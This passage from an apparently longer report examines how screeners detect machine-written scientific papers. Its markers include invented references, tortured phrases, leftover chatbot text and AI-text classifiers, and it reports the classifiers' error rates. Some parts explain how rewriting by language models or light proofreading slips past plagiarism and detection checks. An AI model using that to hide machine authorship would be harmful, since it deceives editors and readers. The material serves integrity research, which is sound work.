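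This case is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a model's inventions by their look. Topaz told 林 that older citation errors were mostly slips in references to real articles, such as wrong page numbers, while AI produces well-formatted references to articles that don't exist, with real specialists as authors and titles that fit the topic. The reference to Williamson and Piattoeva also fits that description. Harzing and Kroonenberg's phantom article, which authors copied from a publisher's formatting example, does not, so the look of an entry can at least suggest a template error.

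The paper's date is better evidence. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, the share of papers with non-existent references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Even if AI caused none of the 2023 cases, the other causes would account for only about a tenth of the early 2026 cases, assuming they stayed equally common. A model is therefore probably the source of an invented reference in a recent paper, but very unlikely to be the source in a paper from 2019. Topaz is more cautious and says that the audit did not establish causes, since paper mills and changes in peer review could also have raised the rate.

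Even if a model invented the entry, the researchers may have used it only for a small task other than writing the manuscript. As Nature (2026) notes, researchers use language models to search the literature, write manuscripts and format bibliographies, and any of these uses can produce a false reference.

### The PNAS commentary

A commentary on the ageing brain shows how much a screener can learn from a reference list. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published it in September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. According to the retraction notice, as summarised in *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the editors had noticed citations that they could not verify, and most of the dozen or so references did not exist in public databases. The commentary's two authors said that they had given Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, the PubMed ID of each paper they were citing and asked it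 for formatted references, and that they had not checked the result before submitting.

The account is plausible. A PubMed ID is a serial number that carries no information about the article. A model that doesn't look the number up can only write something that resembles a reference, and it will usually write something relevant if it knows the topic. The letter in *Intensive Care Medicine* described above gives the same explanation.

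If the account is true, most of the reference list was false even though the authors had chosen real papers for every entry. Someone who saw only the list would probably have guessed that a chatbot had written the whole commentary, but the list would have supported that guess only by showing that the authors used a chatbot somewhere and trusted it.

But according to the notice, they had also used an AI tool to generate the commentary's first figure, which *PNAS* policy forbids. The false references could not have revealed this second, undisclosed use and should not be read as proof of it. The authors' explanation for the references was compatible with it, though, so an innocent explanation should not be treated as clearing the rest of the paper.

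An explanation of this kind can be tested, because authors who started from real papers should still be able to identify them, for example with a list of PubMed IDs. In another case, an author told Retraction Watch that she might have submitted placeholder citations by accident, and sent a new list of 21 sources with copies of the originals. The reporters could verify only four, and most of the copies did not match the list. That is much stronger evidence about the paper than the original false references were.

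Sometimes nobody can say where the false entries came from. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* had published in their journal. The editors could not explain its fake references.

The number of false entries also matters. One in a list of 60 could come from a single careless paste. Topaz described to 林 a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated, and it is hard to imagine that its authors had read the literature they were summarising. He also described two authors whose names recurred on 11 papers in one journal within a year. The papers covered unrelated fields and contained 15 false references in total. A screener who saw only one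 of them would have found perhaps one or two bad references and thought little of it. Together, the 11 papers suggest an organised operation, though mostly because of their range of subjects and the pace of publication, and only slightly because of the references.

### How closely invented references follow machine writing

The main evidence for a general link between language model use and invented references comes from Zhao and colleagues. They estimated language model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts and compared it with the subfield's rate of invented references. The correlation was 0.441 (r² = 0.19), so differences in estimated use account for about a fifth of the variation in that rate between subfields. Individual manuscripts with stronger signs of AI-assisted wording also had more invented references.

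So the link is real and moderately strong. The reason may be that people who let a model write also let it supply their references. It could equally be that hurried authors tend both to use models and to be careless with references, or that fields with sloppier reference lists took up chatbots sooner. The estimate of model use is also statistical, and a paper can have an abstract heavily polished by a model and a reference list that the author typed by hand.

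Zhao and colleagues also looked at the last author of each affected paper, who is the senior author in many fields. By the end of 2022, these authors had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv than authors who wrote in the same field and period, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PMC. On arXiv, 32% of them had published nothing by then. By 2025 the gap had largely closed. Relative to the comparison authors, their output had grown 1.9-fold on arXiv, 3.1-fold on SSRN and 1.3-fold in PMC.

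Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that language models have made it easy for inexperienced authors to produce many papers. They may be right, but newcomers' output tends to grow fast anyway because they start from little or nothing. A control group chosen by field and date contains more established researchers, whose output has less room to multiply. Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns with an alternative control group, which helps, but a comparison with newcomers from before 2020 would be stronger evidence.

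The finding about experience suggests that a conference could prevent many false references by offering a checker to first-time authors. It should not make a screener more confident that a particular newcomer's paper is machine-written, since most newcomers cite nothing false, and those who do may not know the literature well enough to notice the error.

### What moderation and peer review let through

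Very little stops these references at present. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the rate of non-existent references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults that tend to accompany non-existent references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references got through, because moderators accept far more papers than they reject.

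Journals did little better. Zhao and colleagues checked the published PMC versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, and reviewers may have rejected others with worse reference lists. It therefore measures how often false references remain in accepted papers, not how many peer review lets through overall.

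A journal's prestige offers limited reassurance. Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates of false references in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher rates in the least influential tenth, but no steady gradient between them. CBS News reports that the false reference in Topaz's own commentary got past several layers of review before the editor noticed it. False references usually remain after publication. Topaz told 林 that when he and his colleagues finished their audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

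This weakens the common defence that reviewers and editors saw the reference list and raised no objection, since they probably didn't look up any of the references.

### As tools and authors change

A chatbot without a search function writes a reference as it writes anything else, by predicting likely words. A retrieval tool first searches an index of real papers and gives the model the records it finds. If the tool then prints the reference from the record, the model doesn't have to generate one. Tay attributes almost all the fabricated references in these audits to general-purpose chatbots without a search function.

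Web access alone has not always prevented invented references. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) tested GPT-4o with web search in mid-2025 and found that at least a third of its references were not real. Invented references also increased most steeply from mid-2024, even though chatbots were gaining search at the time. Topaz attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper takes from submission to publication. That can't be the full explanation, because Zhao and colleagues see the same delay on preprint servers, which post papers without waiting for journal review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants added to the problem by making it easy to generate citations automatically.

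Tests of newer models have given mixed results. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 had, but the improvement did not last. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer false references.

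In November 2026, Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a study by Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague. They collected 50 well-known quirks of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from the new models, and the newest models hardly ever invented references.

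That evidence is about models, and the number of false references in print may take a while to fall. Given the publication delay that Topaz describes, many journal articles published at the end of 2026 will have been written with tools from that spring, and some authors will keep using free or outdated ones. The most recent figures from the audits above, for papers from early 2026, are the highest so far.

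When the rate of false references in published papers does fall, it will be hard to say why, because publishers have begun to check for them. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already used automated tools and had found no false references in their published papers, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have such tools, according to 李 and 梅. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors. Authors can also run free checkers before they submit. If a 2027 paper has no false references, the reason might be a careful author, a better model, or a journal that checked the first version with software and sent it back.

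Looking up references was never a very sensitive way to find machine-written papers. Suppose that models substantially wrote one biomedical paper in ten in early 2026, and that every invented reference the Topaz audit found came from one of those papers. The audit found invented references in one paper in 277, or 0.36%, so the check would catch only 3.6% of the machine-written papers. Zhao and colleagues report a rise in affected papers of at least 2 percentage points in each of their collections, but even a 2% rate would leave 80% uncaught. An accurate reference list is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the paper, and it will become even weaker evidence as models stop inventing references.

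The errors that remain are harder to find. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Strict demands for citations went with more invalid references. Without such demands, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if a tool that must cite a source for every sentence, and can't easily invent one, attaches a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

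There are hints that models also choose many of the real references in papers that contain false ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the valid references in these papers with those in similar papers that had no false references. The valid references in the affected papers leaned more towards prolific and highly cited authors, as did the invented ones. This tendency was found across thousands of reference lists, and no screener could see it in a single list.

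Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, also thinks that faulty citations of real papers are the bigger problem, and told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that the field is far from being able to detect them. Researchers have started work on this with datasets such as the one in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which consists partly of citations whose meaning its creators deliberately distorted. A model has to identify which of nine kinds of error each citation contains. Even a good program for this would provide weaker evidence about authorship than a lookup does, because a careful reader can disagree with it about whether a paper supports a sentence, but rarely about whether the paper exists. People also misreported their sources long before machines could write.

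## Tortured phrases and leftover chatbot text

Unchecked output can show up in a paper's prose as well as its reference list. Programs that rewrite or generate text sometimes leave wording that no specialist would choose, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", or a chatbot's apology in the middle of a medical case report. Anyone can see such wording, so it counts as a marker, but what it proves depends on which program produced it.

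### How a technical term gets broken

Plagiarism software compares a manuscript with published text and reports matching strings of words. To avoid matches, people who copy have long used "spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms. Ordinary prose usually stays readable after this, though clumsy, but technical terms lose their meaning because it depends on the whole phrase. For example, a spinner might turn "random forest", a machine-learning method, into "arbitrary timberland", which has no technical meaning.

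Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, gave these substitutes their name after finding them in published papers, mainly in computer science. "Signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", and "ant colony" had become "subterranean insect state". When they fed the correct terms to Spinbot, a free online spinner, it returned the same odd phrases. Its output varies between runs. "Artificial intelligence" came out as "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" or "computerized reasoning", so a list of known phrases needs several entries for one term.

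Many examples of tortured phrases come from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. The related-work section of a paper on logistics seemed to consist of rewritten abstracts of the papers it cited. One original abstract reported that a program sorted Turkish tweets by industry with an accuracy of 89.97% for banking, 84.02% for football and 73.86% for telecoms. The rewritten version changed telecoms to "correspondence" but kept the figures, so a reader could trace the passage to its source. Another passage expanded CNN (convolutional neural network) as "Cable News Network". By July 2021 Elsevier had issued expressions of concern (public warnings about papers in doubt) for six of the journal's special issues.

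Another paper in the journal, online since November 2020, cited works with titles such as "Utilizing a counterfeit neural organization". The links were broken or led to unrelated publications. Somebody had probably run a genuine reference list through a spinner, which is another way to produce non-existent references without a chatbot.

### The Problematic Paper Screener

The same three researchers built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that lists suspect papers. It searches Dimensions, a database that holds the full text of many papers, for phrases from a curated list of tortured phrases. In 2025 the list had more than 7,000 entries and the database about 130 million articles, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues. The list has since passed 8,000 entries.

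The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a query can match several words that occur within, say, a five-word window, so it also catches versions of a phrase with an extra word in the middle. Anyone can suggest a phrase, and the administrators add the promising ones that have a low false positive rate. The site screens only published papers and accepts no uploads, though several publishers use its phrases to check manuscripts.

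A match only makes a paper suspect. Volunteers then read it and, if the phrases really are tortured, report it on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, reported that by October 2021 people had classified 744 of the 2,088 listed papers as problematic and had yet to assess the other 1,344.

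The number of different tortured phrases in a paper matters. *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) reports that 416 papers from 2018 contained at least two, as did 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021. On reassessment, at least 98% of the papers that met this threshold were plagiarised. Nearly six million articles appeared in 2021, so if 2% of 1,500 flags were wrong, the screener wrongly flagged about 30 papers, a false positive rate of about one in 200,000. The false negative rate is unknown, because nobody can count the spun papers that contain no listed phrase.

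The yearly counts more than tripled in three years, while scientific publishing as a whole almost doubled in ten, according to Hautemulle. Volunteers found the list's early phrases in papers that were recent at the time, so the list may have covered those years best, which may explain some of the rise.

Later totals aren't comparable with these counts. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,582 flagged papers, of which publishers had retracted only about 2,900. It counts papers with at least five phrases from a list that had grown from 550 to 6,545 entries. The 98% figure applies to the shorter list. A longer list is more likely to produce accidental matches, though the stricter threshold presumably helps to offset that.

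### When the odd phrase is genuine

Some listed phrases, such as "enormous information", have legitimate uses. Dimensions also ignores punctuation, so a query can match words on either side of a full stop. False matches are more likely in fields with looser vocabulary. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues at first took "internal war" for a spun version of "civil war", then found that social scientists use both terms.

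They also tested a search for abbreviations that don't fit the words they stand for, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". In a German repository of social-science documents, their program labelled 9,322 cases as tortured. They had checked 5,048 by hand when they published, and most were harmless. Many were translations, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the initials come from the French name. The search turned up five more problematic documents. A mismatch may look damning in one paper, but it is almost worthless as an automatic flag in this field. The much better figures for tortured phrases depend on people choosing the phrases and reading the matches.

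A paper can also contain tortured phrases because it discusses them. In *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, Besançon (2025) expects the screener to flag his own essay on research fraud for this reason, and relies on a human reader to clear it.

### Searching without the database

The screener depends on Dimensions, so publishers cannot use it to search unpublished manuscripts. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches an article's text directly with regular expressions, which are patterns that match sets of similar strings. A pattern can also require two expressions to occur together, such as "profound learning" and "deep learning". A writer who uses both probably did not choose "profound learning" for style.

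They compared the two methods on articles published from 2020 to 2022 by Hindawi, whose journals paper mills had manipulated on a large scale. Together, the methods flagged 3,371 articles. Both flagged 1,948 of these (58%), the new program alone flagged 507, and the screener alone flagged 916.

Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues then checked the first 200 results by hand. Both methods had found listed expressions in 100 articles. Another 48 were false positives, caused by how the database indexes special characters and figures and how the screener queries it. The remaining 52 were misses, caused by flaws in the phrase list or by the program skipping figures, tables and references.

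This benchmark measures whether two searches for the same phrases agree. It counts an article as a "true positive" if both searches found a phrase in it, even if nobody has established that the article was plagiarised. A publisher can conclude that the direct search is a workable substitute, but would still have to measure how many of the articles it flags are plagiarised.

### Nonsense generators and retracted references

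Two of the site's other detectors look for the output of SCIgen and Mathgen. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen as a spoof about 20 years ago to generate meaningless computer-science papers, and Mathgen does the same for mathematics. Both programs fill fixed templates with random words, so pieces of the templates recur, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". Cabanac and colleagues searched for these strings and had found 264 SCIgen papers and 11 Mathgen papers by October 2021. The SCIgen count had passed 280 by January 2025 (Cabanac, 2025, *Problematic Paper Screener*).

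SCIgen papers are easy to stop. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) notes that arXiv, which screens submissions with text-mining software, had wrongly accepted only one. The editors and reviewers who let so many through elsewhere evidently did not read them.

The "Feet of Clay" detector lists papers that cite retracted work. Cabanac counts more than 764,000 of them, of which about 5,000 cite at least five retracted papers. Citing retracted work is a warning about a paper's reliability but gives almost no evidence of who wrote the text. An honest author may have cited a paper years before its publisher retracted it. If several works in a reference list had already been retracted when they were cited, it is worth asking the author about them.

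### What a tortured phrase proves

A cluster of tortured phrases shows that somebody ran text through a rewriting program and that nobody who knew the field read the result. Usually the text was also copied, since people mainly use these programs to hide copying. The phrases are poor evidence that someone used a language model. When Sage blamed a language model for the phrases in the article described earlier, Cabanac replied that he and his colleagues could reproduce such phrases with Spinbot but not with language models (Retraction Watch).

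Language models can produce tortured phrases if someone asks for them. Besançon had one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, and it turned "visualization research" into "visual analytics inquiry". Few people have a reason to ask for this, so a tortured phrase in a 2025 paper may come from a language model, but a text spinner is the more likely source.

Cabanac described to Retraction Watch how authors defend these phrases. Some say that the phrases already exist in the literature, which is true, but only because other spun papers contain them. Others attribute them to regional or personal style. Besançon answers that researchers who are not native speakers may write awkward sentences but know the terms of their own field. The phrases themselves are often the best evidence against these defences. The Sage article called a pixel-wise analysis a "pixel astute investigation", which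 no dialect of English would explain but a program replacing "wise" with a synonym would. Another defence is that the substitutions minimise textual matches with existing work, which comes close to admitting that the text was spun.

### Leftover chatbot text

Chatbots address the user, apologise and mention their limits, and these remarks end up in a manuscript when someone pastes in an answer without reading it. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collected 500 journal articles and conference papers, most of them by searching Google Scholar for typical phrases and then reading each result. The table gives the share that contained each kind of leftover, and many contained several.

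| Leftover | Share of the 500 documents |
|---|---|
| "I" or "my" where the speaker is the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of a last update or of the end of the training data | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult more recent or authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| Remarks addressed to "you" | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Statement that the writer is a language model | 8.6% |
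| Statement that the writer lacks access to some data | 8.6% |

These shares describe a collection that Glynn assembled by searching for such phrases. They give no idea how often machine-written papers contain them.

Some leftover chatbot text is almost conclusive evidence, because an honest author would write it only when quoting a chatbot. A radiology case report was interrupted mid-sentence by "I don't have access to real-time information or patient-specific data". The introduction to a paper on lithium batteries began with the chatbot's announcement that a possible introduction followed. A paper on vehicle networks contained a request for more details so that the writer could "offer more specific insights".

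"Regenerate response" was the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT, and some authors copied it along with the answer above it. In one correction, authors explained that they had used ChatGPT only to edit the English of some newly added text and had forgotten to delete the label. That is possible. The label shows that the passage went through ChatGPT and that nobody proofread it, but not whether ChatGPT polished the text or invented it.

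It can, however, show an editor where to look next. When the label turned up in the reference list of an article in *PLOS ONE*, the journal checked the whole bibliography and found that 18 of the 76 references did not appear to exist. The retraction notice recorded a claim that the authors had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant, which is hard to reconcile with the label of a ChatGPT button. Glynn points out that if the authors had copied slightly more carefully, the false references might never have been found.

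When a phrase in the table appears in a paper for an innocent reason, it is usually a quotation. Papers about chatbots reproduce their answers, and Glynn's own article contains nearly every phrase in the table. Glynn read each match in context and excluded those that the context justified. Ordinary words also need to be read in context. Glynn's list of search terms includes "up-to-date" and "language model", but Glynn used them only to sort excerpts that a person had already judged suspicious.

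Publication date is a further check. Of the 500 documents, 34 are dated before 2022, when chatbot text would have been very unlikely. Glynn excluded early papers only if a reputable database confirmed the date, because unscrupulous publishers can backdate their articles. An early date on an obscure journal's website therefore does not rule out chatbot use, though it may mean that the match is a false positive.

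Leftover chatbot text also doesn't show whether the use was disclosed, so a screener has to read the acknowledgements before calling it undeclared. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 documents. One of the five formal corrections brought its article into line with the publisher's disclosure policy.

Newer models leave a subtler trace by reusing stock names. Pacifici (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, quotes a preprint by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw, who found "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors across hundreds of separate AI-generated documents. Proofreading will not catch such names because they look ordinary, and they are weak evidence alone because real people may have them. A screener can ask the named institution whether the person works there,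 and a co-author who doesn't exist is a serious finding whatever produced the name.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

A strange phrase can be easier to spot than to trace to its source. In November 2022, a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out on PubPeer that a published paper referred to "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025) found nearly two dozen articles containing the phrase or a close variant, most with authors from Iran. The screener's list now includes the phrase.

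Alexander Magazinov, one of the screener's developers, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to a two-column article from 1959. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that reads straight across the page joins them. He suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase from a scan misread this way and put it into generated text, which other papers then plagiarised.

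Readers of the article offered a simpler explanation. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing slip or a translation program could turn one into the other, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Retraction Watch took up the explanation later the same month. Unlike the 1959 scan, the explanation accounts for the Iranian authors. It also fits the dates. One reader found the phrase in the web version of an abstract from 2020, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found it in papers from 2017 and 2019.

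Snoswell and colleagues also showed that Magazinov was partly right. They gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Its most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

The phrase seems to have at least two origins. A mistranslation probably explains the earliest Iranian papers, and models may have contributed to some of the later ones. The experiment is weaker evidence for the second origin. It shows that the models had learned the error and would repeat it after a suitable opening, but not that they would write the phrase when asked for an ordinary description of a microscope.

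The dispute matters to screeners because this phrase's false positive rate depends on the author. An English-speaking microscopist would hardly ever write it by accident, but an honest Farsi speaker who relies on translation software might. Screeners who treat both alike will mostly flag Iranian researchers.

Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist first noticed, but its reasons included compromised peer review and irrelevant references. Nicholas Wise, who investigates research fraud at the University of Cambridge, had also matched that paper to a Farsi advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram. The advertisement is much stronger evidence of a paper mill than the phrase. Elsevier at first defended another paper, whose editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria.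 Elsevier later issued a correction.

### After the spinners

Someone who wants to disguise copied text no longer needs a program that swaps single words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes experiments in which large language models rewrote text well enough to deceive both human readers and plagiarism software. A model that rewrites whole sentences generally keeps technical terms such as "random forest" instead of turning them into tortured phrases.

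Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, argue that a fixed list is brittle even against new synonyms, and they tested a method that needs no list. It uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to measure how surprising a phrase is. For a phrase of N word-pieces t₁ to t_N, the score is

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | the surrounding words)

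where P is the probability that SciBERT gives to the piece actually used. The program flags phrases that score below −8, which corresponds to an average probability of about one in 3,000 per piece. It then searches a collection of genuine papers for the likely source and looks there for the original term.

This second step is useful because it would give an editor the copied passage as well as a suspicion. It recovered the right term for 23.67% of 300 test phrases, while SciBERT alone recovered none. But Maiti and colleagues supplied the correct source document in that test. The program would probably do worse on a real submission, where it has to find the source first. The method also depends on odd wording, so it doesn't work when the rewriter leaves the terms intact.

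The phrase list is therefore mainly a tool for papers from the years of the spinners. It still works very well on those, since nobody can quietly rewrite the thousands of papers already in print. In 2025, Besançon found tortured phrases in 6,583 papers published by IEEE, an engineering society and large publisher. He says that most of the few hundred he reported on PubPeer remain published. Such totals cover all years, so they can't show whether new cases are becoming rarer. A count by year of publication, with the same phrases and threshold throughout, would show this, but it wouldn't explain a fall. Publishers such as Springer Nature now screen for the phrases, so a fall could mean that they catch more manuscripts or that fewer people use spinners.

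Tortured phrases could also come back through language models. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that as more papers containing them appear in print, models may one day generate them unprompted. "Vegetative electron microscopy" suggests he could be right, since a few faulty pages were enough for a model to learn that phrase.

Leftover chatbot text is easier to remove than any other marker. Glynn notes that light proofreading is enough, and that it leaves invented facts and references in place. An author who knows that editors look for these phrases gains nothing by also checking the content. Correcting a tortured phrase takes more knowledge, because someone has to recognise the standard term it replaced, but the text is still copied after the correction.

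Few cases were known even before authors had much reason to be careful. Around the beginning of 2025, the screener listed more than 70 papers with leftover ChatGPT text, Retraction Watch listed nearly 100 and Glynn listed 500. The counts differ largely because some searches were wider than others, and Glynn's included many obscure journals.

By a rough calculation, leftover chatbot text reveals only a small fraction of machine-written papers. At the 2021 rate, journals published about 12 million articles in 2023 and 2024 together. If models had substantially written one in ten, Glynn's 500 would be one in 2,400 of those 1.2 million papers. A more thorough search would find more, but it would have to find 24 times as many to reach 1%.

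## Text classifiers and word frequencies

Light proofreading removes a chatbot's stray remarks, but the rest of the prose keeps the model's patterns of word choice and rhythm. Text classifiers rely only on these patterns. Readers can't check a classifier's result as they would a reference, so how far to trust it depends on its measured error rates. Error rates for the best commercial tools have fallen greatly since 2023, but they still vary with the genre, the model that generated the text and how much of the text the author supplied.

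### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Developers train a classifier on texts whose origin they know. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, did this with abstracts that *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. They had language models rewrite the abstracts, then trained a small neural network on 3,164 originals and one rewrite of each. The network scored how closely an abstract resembled the rewrites. To decide which scores would count as machine-generated, they ran the network on other human-written abstracts and set a threshold that only 1% of those exceeded. The false positive rate was therefore about 1%, at least for abstracts like these.

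Commercial tools handle longer documents in pieces. Pangram, the classifier that NeurIPS used to screen its position papers, works in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into windows, usually of a few hundred words.
2. It gives each window a score for how machine-like the writing is.
3. It compares the score with thresholds and labels the window human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated.
4. It combines the labels into a result for the whole document.

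Users can also do the last step themselves. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scores each book as

P = 100 × (windows not labelled human-written) / (all windows)

This formula counts a paragraph that a model polished the same as one it wrote, so a book with P = 25 may contain no machine-drafted pages. Long documents also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one window in 2,000, a human-written book of 400 windows would have an 18% chance of at least one flag. A rule for long texts should therefore use the share of windows flagged and disregard a single flag.

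GPTZero's classifier estimates the probabilities that a document is human-written, mixed or AI-written, then reports the most likely category with a confidence level (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*).

Moving the threshold changes few results, because most scores lie close to 0 or 1. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found this pattern in Pangram's scores and recommends a strict threshold of 0.9, which loses few correct flags. But a stricter threshold helps only those honest writers whose scores are in the middle. When Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, raised GPTZero's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate stayed at 0.71%, because the human-written texts it flagged had scores as high as machine text.

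A classifier can also fail badly on a genre it has not seen. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple word-count classifier on Czech newspapers, magazines and books. It was 99% accurate on similar texts, but it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as machine-generated. Commercial tools train on far more varied text, but an error rate measured on blog posts still may not hold for lab reports.

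Pangram's founder has called its detector a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Nobody can explain an individual verdict, so an author whose text is flagged has no specific evidence to rebut.

### Perplexity, and why early tools earned a bad name

Many early detectors measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N word-pieces w₁ to w_N, Al Ali and colleagues first compute the average

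H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to each piece after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of H, so the two always rise and fall together. Models tend to write words that models find likely, so a low value suggests a machine. The method that Maiti and colleagues use to find tortured phrases relies on the same kind of calculation, but looks for text that is too surprising.

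Some human writing is also predictable. In the Czech collection, the average H was 3.30 for human text and 2.14 for text by GPT-4o, but thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT averaged 2.34 because abstracts follow conventions. A threshold halfway between the human and GPT-4o averages would flag roughly 85% of those abstracts, if their scores follow a bell curve.

People who write in a second language ran into the same problem in 2023. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes a test of seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, whose perplexity was especially low, and at least one detector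 flagged 89 of the 91. In July 2023 OpenAI shut down its own detector because of low accuracy, according to The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023).

Much of the distrust of classifiers dates from that period, and it is still justified for many free tools. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers of English had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors that rely on simple word probabilities flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, and a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 93%. Several others flagged fewer than 1%, but a detector can do that by flagging almost no text of any kind. One of these, Binoculars, flagged practically none of the manuscripts, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it also missed more than two thirds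 of the rewrites by every model they tried.

Newer models have made the perplexity method less accurate. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, measured how often a detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human one, where 50% is guessing. On 2026 government prose and rewrites of it by recent models, Binoculars scored 37% and another perplexity-based tool 39%, so both did worse than guessing. The set had only 38 passages, and the models were told to write in a stereotypically machine-like style, which should have made detection easier.

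### False alarms on text from before ChatGPT

The commercial tools do much better. The cleanest evidence comes from texts too old to have been written with a chatbot. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write counterparts of similar length and content. They then tested four detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages as machine-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and a free classifier 95%.

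A score of 0.7 from one tool doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another, which makes it hard to compare them. Jabarian and Imas propose that the user should start with a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they would accept. For a cap x, the user finds for each tool a threshold τ such that

Pr(score ≥ τ | human text) ≤ x

and then compares how much machine text each tool misses at its own threshold. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its accuracy. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero and Originality.ai also did well.

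A cap on the false positive rate is useful because it makes an institution decide in advance how many false accusations it will tolerate. The data can't support the strictest caps, though. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of machine text under a cap of 0.01%, but a single false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the comparison. A journal can get thresholds for its own kind of text by repeating the exercise on manuscripts it received before November 2022.

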